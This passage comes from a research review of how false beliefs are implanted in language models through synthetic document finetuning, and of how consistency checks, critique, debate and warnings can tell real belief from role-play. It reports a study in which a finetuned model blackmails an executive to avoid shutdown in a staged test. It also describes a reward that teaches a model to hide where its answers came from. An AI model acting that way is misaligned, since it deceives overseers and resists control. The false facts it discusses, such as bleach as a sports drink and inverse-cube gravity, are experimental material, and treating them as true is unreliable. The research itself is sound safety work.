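The author then tried to match these scores without training. Stating the false fact in the system prompt did poorly on everything except the knowledge questions. Adding ten worked examples, each with a false fact in the prompt and an answer that went along with it, raised the open-ended score considerably. These examples used common misconceptions, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. When the examples instead used blatant falsehoods, such as that Alexis de Tocqueville was the first president of the United States, the prompted model beat the trained one on all four measures.

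The blatant examples seemed to work as an instruction to pretend, so the author gave that instruction directly. The new system prompt began, "Pretend that the following false fact is true," and told the model to answer all questions accordingly. With this prompt, the unedited model scored 100% on all four measures.

Wang and colleagues used additional tests to see whether a belief was superficial, such as telling the model that it had recently been trained on something false or putting the true universe context in its prompt. The pretending model still scored at or near 100% when the author added these tests. Wang and colleagues also translated the questions into other languages, and in an informal trial the pretence carried over into Spanish.

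The author concluded that these measures can't tell a model that believes a fact from one that is role-playing belief. A consistency check has the same problem. If a model has been told in its prompt that the claim that honey spoils quickly is false, but all its answers still fit that claim, the answers agree with one another on that point. Agreement among answers doesn't show that the model believes them, let alone that they are true.

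One objection is that the author cheated by telling a model to pretend. A pregnancy test is a good test even though someone can fool it by adding hormones to a urine sample, and the four measures may be good tests for models that nobody has told to pretend. The author accepts this for ordinary models. But if researchers use the measures to develop methods of implanting beliefs, a method could raise the scores by teaching the model to pretend.

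Some evidence suggests that ordinary SDF doesn't work this way. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats that explicitly told it to treat false facts as true, it went back to giving true answers once they removed the instruction. An SDF model is tested without any such instruction, so if it is pretending, it must have learned from the documents to do so unprompted.

Documents can apparently teach a model something like playing along. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3-32B on documents stating that a claim is false but that "Qwen3" believes it. The trained model acted as though the claim were true moderately often. Since the documents had told it the claim was false, it was probably acting the way they described Qwen3 as acting. Putting the same description in the prompt had no such effect. The result means that high scores after SDF can't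 rule out pretending, though it isn't direct evidence that honey models pretend, because ordinary SDF documents are about cakes and honey and don't describe the model's beliefs.

A tester can at least use the pretending model as a control. If a consistency check finds as few contradictions in the pretending model as in the SDF model, the result doesn't distinguish them, and the tester needs other evidence of belief.

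### A belief that could hurt someone

The honey post describes a search for a question that a model playing along would answer differently from one that held the false belief. Developers train most chatbots to avoid harming users, so a model that was pretending might stop when keeping up the pretence would hurt someone. A model that held the belief would see no harm and would keep answering as if it were true.

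For this test, the author chose the false claim that bleach is an effective sports drink because it replaces electrolytes lost in sweat. Claude wouldn't write the documents, so the author used a Qwen model instead. The author then trained Llama 3.3 70B as before. The test questions resembled ordinary requests from users who clearly planned to drink undiluted bleach. In one, a dehydrated person without any Gatorade asks whether they can drink bleach for energy instead. The danger had to be obvious because Llama kept playing along when the bleach was diluted or the user's plan was vague.

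The author expected the SDF model to score high and the prompted models to score low, but no model scored high. The best result in the post, 20%, came from the model instructed to pretend.

The cause of the failure is unclear. The author's main guess is that the training was too short. It used three passes through 10,000 documents, while Wang and colleagues got their best results with Llama from four passes through 40,000, and the bleach claim is unusually hard to believe. SDF also may not instil real beliefs, and the author counts the result as some evidence for that. The author doubts that the questions themselves prevent models from scoring high, since Llama readily recommends Gatorade, which it does believe is a sports drink.

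A reply to the post reached a similar conclusion by pointing out that the bleach model had also scored very low on the open-ended and generative distinguish measures, so it didn't seem to have learned the fact. The replier guessed that Qwen had been uncomfortable with the task and had written poor documents, some of which never stated the fact clearly or later contradicted it. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that consistent documents matter a great deal. If the reply is right, the experiment compared several models that didn't believe in the bleach drink, and the harm test still hasn't been tried.

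The reply suggested removing the bad documents or choosing a fact that is dangerous only in combination with something else. For example, a tester could implant the belief that uranium is lighter than air, then ask whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. Such a fact should be easier to write about.

The Qwen3 persona experiment gives the idea some support. The model adopted the claims attributed to "Qwen3" much less often when they would have harmed the user, as one would expect if harm tends to interrupt role-play. But the honey post also describes a case where harm didn't interrupt it. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, complied with a harmful request in a scenario written about Claude and Anthropic, even when a tag marked the scenario as fiction. A model may therefore still be playing a part when it gives harmful advice. It may also refuse simply because it learned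 the fact badly.

### One model for any false fact

Sutradhar and Roger used a single model that takes its false fact from a tag in the prompt, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. They ran into the problem of playing along, because a model that reads a fact in its prompt can easily repeat it without believing it.

They therefore made the scoring stricter. A grading model checks whether a response acts on the fact and whether it names the tag or the system prompt as the source. A response fails if it contains a phrase such as "the provided facts say", even if the phrase appears only in the reasoning before the answer. This would catch a model that is playing along only if it mentions its instructions.

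The documents about true facts keep the model from learning to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Some of the ordinary requests come with an empty tag or an unrelated fact. Without these examples, the model drifted from its normal behaviour and started to mention the tag.

On simple questions about unseen facts, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.65 after 100 training facts to 0.86 after 10,000, or about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in facts. Leaving out responses that cited the prompt lowered the rate to about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. Adding more documents about each fact helped less. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, the rate of belief without citing the prompt was 0.28 with 100 documents per fact and 0.32 with 500.

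The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so the results may overstate how well the method works. Sutradhar and Roger also tried 50 false claims from two public datasets, including that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable. On these claims, the rate without citing was only about 0.16 after 100 training facts but rose to about 0.6 after 4,000.

In tasks that require reasoning from the fact, the tagged model came close to ordinary SDF models trained on a single fact, except when the fact concerned events after the training cutoff. Its training data contained nothing about those events, so it tended to cite the prompt as its source. It also cited the prompt much more often than the SDF models did in practical tasks such as debugging code.

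The difference was clearer when questions contradicted the implanted fact. If a tag moved New York to the Himalayas, for example, a tester might ask which ferries give the best view of the city's skyline. Ordinary SDF models kept to the implanted fact more often here, whatever the class of fact. They also did better when the user asked whether the model was sure and then claimed to have checked authoritative sources that said the opposite. In one set of these conversations, the original model still asserted the tagged fact at the end 0.6% of the time and the tagged model 47%. Two rebuttals are a mild challenge compared with a debate or a request for self-critique, so a belief that gives way this early is a poor substitute for one from SDF.

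Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, played along more openly. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but the rate of doing so without citing the prompt was at most 20%. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that most of its apparent belief was tag-following. A tester who checked only whether the answers fit the fact would have concluded that the model firmly believed it.

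### Rewarding the model for not mentioning the tag

To stop the model from citing the tag or system prompt as its source, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the responses that earn a reward. The reward was 1 if the model acted on the fact and never cited either source, and 0 otherwise. The model then cited them less often, even on kinds of question the reward hadn't covered, and on some of those it nearly matched ordinary SDF. When users pushed back, it stuck to the fact in 55% of conversations, up from 47%.

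They warn against taking these scores at face value. The reward is nearly the same as their main measure of belief, and a model can earn it by no longer mentioning the tag, without changing its belief. A model that has learned to hide the source of its answers would look just like one that has come to believe them.

Some of their failed attempts show how easily this kind of reward goes wrong. An early version gave partial credit for referring to the prompt indirectly. The model then acted on the fact 95% of the time, but on direct questions it cited the prompt in 78% to 93% of those responses. In another run, with a higher learning rate, the belief rate reached 100%, but the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing, leaving little text in which it could mention the tag.

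Sutradhar and Roger are also cautious about facts that concern the model's own situation. They don't claim that the model believed these facts, because its behaviour can't show whether it believed them or went along with them. They placed a trained Qwen3.6-27B in a staged scenario where an email assistant can use an executive's affair to blackmail him and avoid being shut down. Telling the model in the tag that the scenario was a real deployment made no clear difference. It blackmailed him in 8 of 120 runs, compared with 13 of 120 without that fact. A goal of putting results before ethics had more effect, but only as an instruction in the system prompt, where it raised blackmail from 11 to 23 of 60 runs. When the tag stated the same goal as a fact about the assistant, the model blackmailed him in 14 of 60 runs. For facts about the outside world, they also read the model's activations with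 a tool called the Jacobian lens, which doesn't rely on what the model says about itself.

Even a response that meets the stricter standard for belief can contradict itself. In one example, the tag contained the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked about company records that put Apple's founding in Cupertino in 1976, OLMo-2-7B, a small trained model, kept to this claim and blamed the confusion on a 2006 rebranding that never happened. The grader counted this as belief without citing. But in the same answer, the model wrote that a designer had drawn Apple's logo in 1977, eighteen years before the founding date in the tag.

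## Asking about the consequences of the false fact

When asked how hot the oven should be, the cake model answers 450°F, and it usually gives the same answer when the question is reworded. A stronger check is to ask about things that would be different if cakes baked at 450°F, such as how soon a bakery's ovens wear out, without ever mentioning the baking temperature. If the false fact has changed only some of those answers, they may contradict one another.

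### Questions that don't give the fact away

To write such questions, a tester can start from the universe context and ask what people in that world would buy, build or measure differently. Bakers who work at 450°F might need stricter rules about burns, spend more on repairs and want a higher default setting on their ovens. The tester then turns one of these differences into an ordinary request, such as programming a smart oven's cake setting.

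Questions need careful wording because they can suggest the belief they are meant to detect. "What precautions do bakers take with such hot ovens?" invites any model to agree that the ovens are very hot. One of Slocum and colleagues' tasks for the false fact about Fibonacci ratios has a similar problem. It asks the model to repair a trading program and mentions that small investors seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels, which is much of the implanted fact. Giving the same task to the unedited model shows how much of the answer comes from the wording.

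The check also needs a rule that links the answer to the implanted fact, and the rule should hold whether or not the fact is true. Suppose a model says that cakes bake at 450°F and then writes oven software with a cake setting of 350°F. The model has contradicted itself, because hardly anyone would dispute the rule that the cake setting should match the temperature at which cakes bake. Now suppose it says 450°F and then gives the usual lifetime for a bakery oven. We might expect hotter baking to wear ovens out sooner, but ovens in that world might be sturdier. The two answers seem odd together, but a check that counted them as a contradiction would also raise false alarms about models with sound beliefs.

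### Oven software, safety rules and maintenance budgets

Slocum and colleagues used three tests of this kind on their 24 false facts:

| Test | What the model has to do | Example for the cake | An answer that mentions neither version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Complete a realistic piece of work to which the fact is relevant | Write code for a smart oven | Left out as ambiguous |
| Causal implications | Answer a question about a direct consequence of the fact | Describe safety rules about heat in commercial bakeries | Normally counts as belief in the true fact |
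| Rough numerical estimates | Work out a quantity that the fact would change | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment | Left out as ambiguous |

The practical tasks look little like the training documents. The trading task, for example, lists five software tools and several requirements, including execution in under a millisecond. The SDF model's plan relied on "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring", the invented effect from the universe context. It cited the invented Dr. Marconi, and its code included the ratios 0.236, 0.382 and 0.618. An unedited model with the false fact in its system prompt produced a similar plan.

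The AlphaEdit model, whose weights the researchers had edited directly, also used Fibonacci levels. But it listed 50% and 78.6% alongside the other three, as ordinary chart analysis does, and didn't mention any unconscious attraction to these prices. Real traders use Fibonacci levels too, so mentioning them is weak evidence that the model believes the implanted fact.

The question about causal implications contained fewer hints of the false fact. In it, a university committee asked whether finance students should take more psychology and neuroscience or spend the time on traditional quantitative methods. The SDF and prompted models both recommended psychology and neuroscience, citing the invented brain scans and a hedge fund's invented 23% improvement in prediction. The AlphaEdit model argued for both sides, suggested a mixture and did not mention Fibonacci.

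For the numerical question, the models had to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of programmes in the northeastern United States that combine behavioural psychology with quantitative finance. The SDF model assumed 14 programmes with 68 students each, added some research income and arrived at $66 million. The prompted model estimated $23 million and the AlphaEdit model $23.4 million. These two totals were almost the same, although the prompted model named the invented effect as a reason for the programmes' growth and the AlphaEdit model never mentioned it. A check that compared only the totals could therefore miss a belief that is plain in the working. One answer per model is too few to show whether the belief raised the SDF model's total.

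The SDF model also made an arithmetic mistake when it multiplied 952 students by $64,350, getting $61,281,200 instead of $61,261,200. A consistency check could rightly flag this, but a tester shouldn't count that as detecting the false belief, because the error has nothing to do with Fibonacci ratios.

### Grading an answer that never mentions the temperature

A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4, compared each response with the true and false universe contexts and picked the context that the response fitted better. The implanted belief rate excludes responses the grader labelled ambiguous. Many answers about bakery equipment never mention a baking temperature, so the rate depends heavily on how the grader classifies those answers.

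For the practical tasks, the grader's instructions were to call a response ambiguous unless it showed specific knowledge that the model couldn't have picked up from the task itself. The instructions for the estimates were similar, and even belief in the true fact required an explicit sign, such as a mention of 350°F. For causal implications, however, a response that didn't mention the false fact normally counted as belief in the true one, on the reasoning that a model that hadn't learned a surprising falsehood wouldn't mention it.

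Suppose 30 out of 100 answers rely on 450°F, 10 rely on 350°F and 60 mention neither. The rules for estimates exclude those 60, so the implanted belief rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The rules for causal implications count them, so the rate is 30%. A lower rate on one test therefore doesn't show that the false fact influenced the answers less.

The rate can also hide contradictions. On practical tasks and estimates, the grader had to judge a response by its most important part if only minor details conflicted with it. An answer that sets the oven to 450°F but gives 350°F in a less important place can therefore count as belief, even though a consistency check is meant to find that kind of conflict.

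Even clean answers can disagree with one another when the average rate is high. Suppose a model follows the implanted fact with probability p on each of m questions, follows the true fact otherwise, and does so independently each time. The chance that all m answers fall on the same side is

pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ.

With p = 0.9 and m = 5, this comes to about 0.59, so about 41% of sets of five questions contain a disagreement even though the belief rate is 90%. Real answers are unlikely to be independent, since a model may get the same one or two questions "wrong" every time. Still, to find out how coherent a belief is, a tester should compare the answers with one another as well as average them.

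### Which methods carry the fact into related answers

Slocum and colleagues plot the rates on these tests but don't give the numbers. On practical tasks, SDF and prompting both produced high belief rates for every class of fact except the egregious ones. Both methods also affected answers to causal questions and numerical estimates, including some several steps removed from the fact. Belief in cubic gravity, for instance, changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

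The researchers also translated their open-ended questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Belief rates were the same as in English, even though all the documents were in English. Asking a model the same question in two languages would therefore probably catch few of these false beliefs.

It isn't surprising that prompting did well, since the false fact is in front of the model whenever it writes an answer.

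AlphaEdit mostly failed all three tests, probably because it changes the link between one subject and one object, at a single layer of the model. Slocum and colleagues give the example of changing the capital of France from Paris to Rome. A question about where French ministers work may never produce the activation that the edit is tied to, so the model answers from its old knowledge of Paris. Similarly, an edit to "the optimal temperature for cake baking" may leave the model's knowledge of recipes, ovens and bakery kitchens unchanged.

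If the edit also fails on the direct question, the model's answers are all true and consistent. Testers should exclude these cases because the model has no false belief for the check to detect.

### The length of a year on Mars

Cubic gravity makes a good worked example because physics supplies an exact linking rule. The earlier calculation for Mars works for any law in which the pull of gravity is proportional to 1/rⁿ. With a planet's year T in Earth years and its distance r in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, the general rule is

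T = r⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ᐟ².

For Mars, r is 1.524. The implanted law (n = 3) gives an orbital period of 2.32 Earth years, while the real law (n = 2) gives 1.88, which matches the recorded value.

The tester asks three separate questions: how gravity weakens with distance, how far Mars is from the Sun, and how long Mars takes to go around it. Suppose the model answers that gravity follows an inverse cube law, that the distance is 1.524 and that the period is 1.88 years. The tester can rearrange the rule to find the exponent that the last two answers imply:

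n = 2 ln T / ln r − 1 = 2 ln 1.88 / ln 1.524 − 1 ≈ 2.0.

The model's figures for Mars imply an exponent of 2, but its answer about gravity gives 3. The tester didn't need to look up the law of gravity to find this contradiction. But the three answers alone don't show which one is false, and someone who trusted the model's physics might conclude that it had misremembered the Martian year.

Mars is not even the best planet to ask about. If the model says that a Martian year is "about two years", the answer is close to both 1.88 and 2.32. The two laws differ much more for planets farther out:

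| Planet | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Year under the inverse square law | Year under the inverse cube law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.88 | 2.32 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.9 | 27.0 |
| Neptune | 30.1 | 165 | 906 |

The wording of the question also matters. If the tester asks the model to calculate the Martian year from the law of gravity, it may use the cubic law correctly and get 2.32 years, which agrees with the false belief. But the model is more likely to recall 1.88 years from its original training if the tester just asks how long a Martian year is. The check is most likely to find a contradiction if the tester asks both questions.

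The universe context could describe some mechanism that preserves the length of every planet's year, in which case the formula no longer links the answers and a Martian year of 1.88 years is no contradiction. But under an exact inverse cube law, a slight disturbance would send a planet on a circular orbit spiralling into the Sun or away from it, so the documents would also have to explain why the solar system is still there. A tester who understands the subject can keep asking about consequences until they find one that the universe context doesn't explain.

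### News events with few consequences

A false recent event is much harder to catch this way. One of the before-cutoff facts is that Jedek, a language of Peninsular Malaysia, became extinct in March 2022 when its last speaker died at 87. A tester could ask how many people speak Jedek today, or whether children still learn it. There are few other consequences to ask about, and a model that has read almost nothing else about Jedek may answer every question as if the language were extinct.

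Some before-cutoff facts do have wider consequences. In the false version of the 2022 Kansas vote, the amendment passed and triggered a ban on abortions after six weeks. This should change answers about how late in pregnancy a Kansas clinic can treat someone, and about where patients from neighbouring states go. But laws can change, courts can block them and clinics can close for other reasons, so the consequences are less certain than in physics. A model that gives an inconsistent answer may be able to explain it by inventing a later court ruling.

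A check may have no contradictions to find when the false fact is an after-cutoff one. In two of the five after-cutoff facts, a newsworthy event fails to happen: the uprising against Syria's Assad government in December 2024 was crushed, and President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs before they took effect. A model whose training data ended before the uprising would answer that Assad governs Syria, which fits the false version. Even an unedited model would give false answers that agree with one another, so the check would measure how old the model's knowledge is rather than how well the documents implanted the false fact.

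### Evidence that the spread is incomplete

Other experiments found that models often believe an implanted fact without believing its consequences. One researcher tested this with truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The researcher used Llama 3 models with three billion and eight billion weights and implanted three false facts separately: the bad baking tips, arithmetic that varies from place to place, and the 2024 discovery of an invented dwarf planet. For each fact, the researcher wrote 20 statements that would be more likely if the fact were true, their negations, and some unrelated statements.

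In the smaller cake model, the average probability that the probe gave the implanted claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and the average for the related statements rose from 0.48 to 0.75. In the larger cake model, the average for the implanted claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the average for the related statements barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.45. The results for the dwarf planet were similar. In the larger model, only the false arithmetic clearly spread to the related statements, whose average rose from 0.44 to 0.60.

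The smaller model's wider spread was partly indiscriminate, because its probabilities also shifted for unrelated statements, such as the claim that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. The larger model's probabilities for such statements mostly stayed the same. A consistency check should work better on a model whose implanted belief changes while neighbouring beliefs do not.

These results don't directly measure contradictions, however. For example, one statement related to the dwarf planet was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. A model can consistently believe that the planet exists and doubt that schools have changed their curricula. The experiment also used only 20 related statements per fact and two fairly small models, so the difference between the two model sizes may not generalize.

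*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared SDF with training on conversations in which one side expressed either liberal or conservative views. After training on the conversations, models changed their answers to direct political questions, and the effect weakened as the questions moved further from the conversations' topics. The training still affected the models' results on a practical task that tested for gender bias. The SDF models trained on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. Their sentiment changed on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour on practical tasks didn't change.

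The gradual fading with distance therefore came from the conversations, while the SDF models showed no effect beyond closely related questions. A change of sentiment also differs from a change of fact, because a model could learn that battery farms are crueller than it had believed and still give a recipe for roast chicken without contradicting itself.

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, tested how well two Gemini 1.5 models could use facts learned from fine-tuning. They trained nearly 700 models on different mixtures of facts and formats and tested each on six kinds of task. Some tasks were direct questions about a fact. Others were problems in which the fact would be a useful step. For example, a model that had learned that a certain diplomat met 107 members of the Australian parliament had to estimate how many members a diplomat should plan to meet. The researchers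 kept only tasks that the models could solve in all five attempts with the information in the prompt.

Models did poorly on the reasoning problems even when they could state the facts if asked directly. Training on worked examples of such reasoning helped with the problems but made the models worse at answering direct questions. Wikipedia-style articles were among the least effective training formats. Models learned the facts better from question-and-answer pairs, even when the test was to fill in a gap in an article. Numbers were especially hard to learn. The models usually got the order of magnitude right and the number wrong, as when one answered 912 instead of 578.

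At first sight, this contradicts the success of SDF, which trains on documents and then expects the model to reason from them.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is the amount of text. Zhao and colleagues used about 10,000 characters per fact, or roughly 2,500 tokens. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens per fact, some 8,000 times as much, and their models typically didn't show belief until they had trained on one to five million tokens. Each fact in Slocum and colleagues' work combines perhaps a dozen claims, but each claim still had hundreds of times as much text. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose small datasets like those ordinary customers use, and they expected different trends at a scale closer to a model's original training. Their finding about articles may therefore apply only to small amounts of text, not to documents in general.

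Zhao and colleagues also trained each model on at least 20 facts, and accuracy fell as they increased the number to 4,000, even though they added text in proportion. A model with a single implanted fact doesn't have to match many new numbers to many new people. The number 450 also appears in many documents, which should make it easier to retain than the number of parliamentarians a diplomat met.

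Model size could explain part of the difference from the probing experiment, since the main SDF tests used a model with 70 billion weights. But the evidence on size is mixed. In the probing experiment, the related statements moved less in the larger model. When Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in models with one billion to 72 billion weights, the larger models believed them at least as firmly as the smaller ones. However, they asked about the facts directly or compared the true and false versions, and didn't measure how far the facts spread.

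The results also depend on the kind of consequence tested. A recipe or an oven program has to state a temperature, so a model that believes the right temperature is 450°F has an obvious place to use it. Updated school curricula and a kinder attitude to chickens follow less directly from the implanted facts. An experiment that asks about such loosely connected consequences can find little spread even if the model has fully accepted the fact.

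The model may also be remembering consequences from its training documents instead of inferring them, and this possibility matters more for a consistency check. The universe context already describes likely consequences of the false fact, and the documents apply the fact in many settings. If one document explains why bakeries replace their ovens so often, a later question about oven maintenance may test whether the model remembers that document, not whether it can work out what follows from 450°F. The SDF model's answers about finance courses and tuition revenue support this suspicion, because they repeat names and findings from the universe context. Documents that cover many consequences would make the false fact spread widely on the tests of Slocum and colleagues, even in a model that reasons from new facts as poorly as the Gemini models did.

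This would also explain why variety among the documents helped a lot on questions about consequences but little on direct questions. More varied documents could teach the model to reason with the fact, but they could equally just contain more of the answers. The published experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

A tester could keep some consequences out of the documents to tell whether the model reasons from the false fact or only repeats what the documents say. For cubic gravity, the tester would search all 40,000 documents, remove any that give the length of a planet's year, and train the model on the rest. If the trained model then said that Jupiter takes 27 years to go around the Sun, it would have worked out the answer from the false law. If it said 12 years, the check would have found a contradiction on a point the documents didn't cover.

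Questions about the consequences of a false fact need answers that the model can't simply recall from the documents. The answers must also follow from the fact by a rule strict enough that an inconsistent answer can't be explained away. In physics and arithmetic, a tester can use exact rules to derive consequences many steps removed from the implanted fact. In baking, the rules become imprecise after a step or two. If the implanted fact is that a golfer turned down a contract, there may be hardly anything to ask beyond what the documents already say.

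## Challenging the belief with criticism, debate and longer reasoning

When a false fact has few consequences to ask about, a tester can challenge the belief directly. For example, the tester asks the model how Kansas voted on abortion in 2022, and the model gives the implanted answer, that the amendment passed. The tester then tells the model to look for mistakes in that answer, argues against it, or makes the model think for longer before it replies. If the model ends up saying that the amendment failed, it has contradicted its first answer.

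Criticism, debate and longer reasoning might help if the model still retains the truth from its original training. The model may answer a plain question about gravity using only the new documents, but asking it to examine its answer might lead it to use the earlier material too.

True knowledge can survive in a model that asserts the opposite. In the experiments of *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B on false facts and scored true and false statements with a probe on its activations. They measured the surviving belief in the true fact as

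s = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. The margin varied from fact to fact, and some models kept representing the true fact while asserting the false one. However, this training data followed an instruction to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. Ordinary SDF documents describe a world where the fact is true, and less of the old knowledge may survive them.

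A model may give up a correct answer when someone objects to it, so a changed answer isn't always a sign of hidden knowledge. The tester therefore has to challenge true answers in the same way. The challenge is useful only if the model drops false answers more often than true ones.

### Warning the model about its training

Slocum and colleagues' simplest challenge was a system prompt that begins, "You were just finetuned on something false." It tells the model to answer according to what it actually believes, using common sense and first principles. They then asked the same open-ended questions as in the unchallenged test and graded the answers the same way.

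The warning lowered the SDF models' belief rate only slightly. The implanted beliefs persisted in most classes of facts, and the exceptions were among the egregious ones. Models that had the false fact only in their prompt abandoned it much more often.

In the published answers about Kansas, only the SDF model gave the false result, that "according to verified information" the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it, and used the amendment's real name, "Value Them Both", although the universe context had changed this to "Value the Unborn". The AlphaEdit model also gave the true result, while claiming to be "not bound by any finetuning".

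With a more detailed warning, SDF models became slightly less likely to repeat the implanted fact, and prompted models became much less likely to. In one version, the researchers told the model that some of its recent responses had supported a false belief. In another, they added that its training had taught it something false, so it should question even what it deeply believed. Putting the warning in the system prompt rather than the user's message made little difference.

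An overseer who doesn't know the truth could still use such a warning, but would have to attach it to every question, including those the model answers correctly. The warning changes few of the SDF models' false answers, so the overseer would find few of them this way.

### Asking the model to find the error

In another test, the researchers ask an open-ended question and get an answer that fits the implanted fact. They then tell the model that a different language model with some false beliefs wrote this answer. They ask it to identify exactly what is false and then answer the original question again. The grader assesses the final answer.

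Belief in egregious facts fell substantially in these tests, but the SDF models usually failed to find the falsehood when the facts were more plausible. The researchers also told the model either that it had written the text itself or that another model had. In some cases, it was moderately better at finding the falsehood when told that another model had written the text.

In the Kansas example, the SDF model accepted that the text must contain an error but looked for it in the wrong place. It objected to the claim that the vote had triggered a six-week abortion ban, then agreed that the ban was the six-week one and concluded that the amendment had passed. The prompted model also said at first that the amendment had passed, but after the criticism it said that 59% of voters had rejected it. A check that compared the first and last answers would therefore flag the prompted model but not the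 SDF model.

### The two answers of the gravity model

The model trained on cubic gravity uses the inverse cube law when it solves physics problems. But when the researchers ask it to criticise a text that states this law, it can identify the law as false.

A check can turn this split into a direct contradiction. Suppose the tester asks how the pull between two masses changes when the distance between them doubles. The model answers that it falls to an eighth (1/2³), as the inverse cube law predicts. The tester then shows it a text that gives the same figure and asks what is wrong with it. The model replies that the figure should be a quarter (1/2²), as the inverse square law predicts.

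The model called a figure false after giving that figure itself, which breaks a consistency rule of the kind Fluri and colleagues described. The tester can see this without knowing any physics or working out a consequence such as the length of a Martian year. The same procedure works for any claim the model makes.

One objection is that a compliant model, told in the instruction that the text contains an error, might reject whatever the text claims. But the Kansas model received the same kind of instruction and didn't reject the central claim. The tester could check this by giving the gravity model a text with the inverse square law and telling it that this text also contains an error. If the model rejected both laws, the split would come from the instruction.

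It makes sense that egregious facts produce this split. The inverse square law appears in a great many textbooks, derivations and exam answers, and a request to find errors may draw on that material more than a request to solve a problem does. The original training data contains far less about the Kansas vote and almost nothing about the speakers of Jedek. A model asked to criticise a text about Jedek has little to compare it with except the synthetic documents.

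Another experiment in the paper supports this. The researchers restated a false fact in the system prompt of models that had already learned it through SDF. This slightly strengthened belief in subtle and before-cutoff facts but significantly weakened belief in egregious ones. Stating a wild claim outright may make its conflict with the rest of the model's knowledge easier to notice, whereas in a physics problem the model can use the cubic formula without checking whether it is true.

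It may be a mistake to ask which law the gravity model really believes. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* describes language models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. The gravity model may have one tendency when it calculates and another when it criticises. A consistency check can detect this conflict without settling which law the model believes, but only if it includes both kinds of task, because ten physics problems in a row could all get cubic answers.

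### Four turns of debate

In the debate test, Claude Sonnet 4 plays the opponent for four turns, with instructions to point out contradictions that the implanted fact causes and to convince the edited model that the fact is false. This opponent has more information than a consistency check would, because it knows which belief to attack.

SDF models kept the implanted belief for most classes of fact, while prompted models often abandoned it. The SDF models also argued back, citing supporting details from the universe context to try to persuade the opponent.

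The opponent's arguments in the published Kansas debate were rather poor, though. The opponent kept returning to the narrow margin and asked how a vote of 52% to 48% could have changed the law so quickly. But 52% is enough to pass an amendment that needs a simple majority. The SDF model also referred to strong opposition in "suburban areas like Camden County", and the opponent repeated the name without objecting, although Kansas has no Camden County. In the turns printed in the paper, the opponent never told the SDF model that voters had rejected the amendment.

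The SDF model therefore had to defend an internally plausible story against an opponent who mostly objected that it was surprising. It conceded that the electorate was divided and that court challenges continued, but both are compatible with the amendment passing. A better opponent would have asked for the county's population or for the result in Johnson County, the real suburban county outside Kansas City.

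The prompted model conceded more, but its concession is hard to grade. By the end it had apologised for a narrative that didn't "entirely add up", without saying that the amendment had failed. A tester who looked only for a reversed answer would conclude that the model had kept its position, while one who also looked at confidence would conclude that it had retreated. Testers have to choose between these rules before the debate starts.

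The researchers also challenged models with facts about the outside world that conflicted with the implanted belief, but SDF models didn't give it up. They often replied that the matter "requires a nuanced understanding" and stayed vague enough to keep both claims. A tester who gets such a reply should ask for a specific answer, such as a number or a yes or no. If the belief is about gravity, for example, the tester can ask what fraction of the force remains when the distance doubles.

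A different conversation came closer to what an overseer could do without knowing the truth. In the test described earlier, where models had to guess what they had recently been taught, the researchers added help from a second language model that didn't know the implanted fact. Four turns of conversation could help a model name the subject accurately. This measures whether the model can find the subject, not whether it rejects the claim, and the second model may only be finding what the training made prominent.

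### Distraction, danger and a web search

In one of several other tests, Slocum and colleagues checked whether SDF merely teaches a model to give the false answer when it sees a familiar phrase. People who try to get around a chatbot's training often bury their request among unrelated but provocative questions, which can weaken habits learned in shallow fine-tuning. The researchers surrounded questions about the implanted fact with 2, 3, 5 or 10 such distractions, and the SDF models' belief rate didn't fall.

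The researchers also set the belief against the model's training to avoid harm by writing scenarios in which acting on the false fact would hurt someone. They compared SDF models with an unedited model told to pretend the fact was true. On subtle and before-cutoff facts, the pretending model dropped the false fact much more often than the SDF models did. Danger therefore seems to separate belief from pretence here, unlike in the bleach experiment. But adding danger doesn't help a consistency check find the false belief, because the SDF model gives the same false answer in safe and dangerous settings.

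Only authoritative evidence substantially reduced the SDF models' belief in the implanted fact. To present this evidence, the researchers placed a model in a made-up setting where it could search the web, and prefilled its response with a search that returned the universe context for the true fact.

The control experiment suggests that this happened because models give great weight to whatever a search returns, true or false, rather than because they recognised the truth. When the search returned the false universe context to an unedited model, that model moved towards the falsehood, and for most classes of fact the shift was comparable in size. The same text had less effect when it came from a user, though a more confident and authoritative user had more influence. It had the least effect in the system prompt.

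A search result also brings in outside information, so it isn't strictly part of a consistency check. If an overseer lets the model look things up during the test, a change of answer may be due more to the web page than to any conflict within the model.

### Letting the model think for longer

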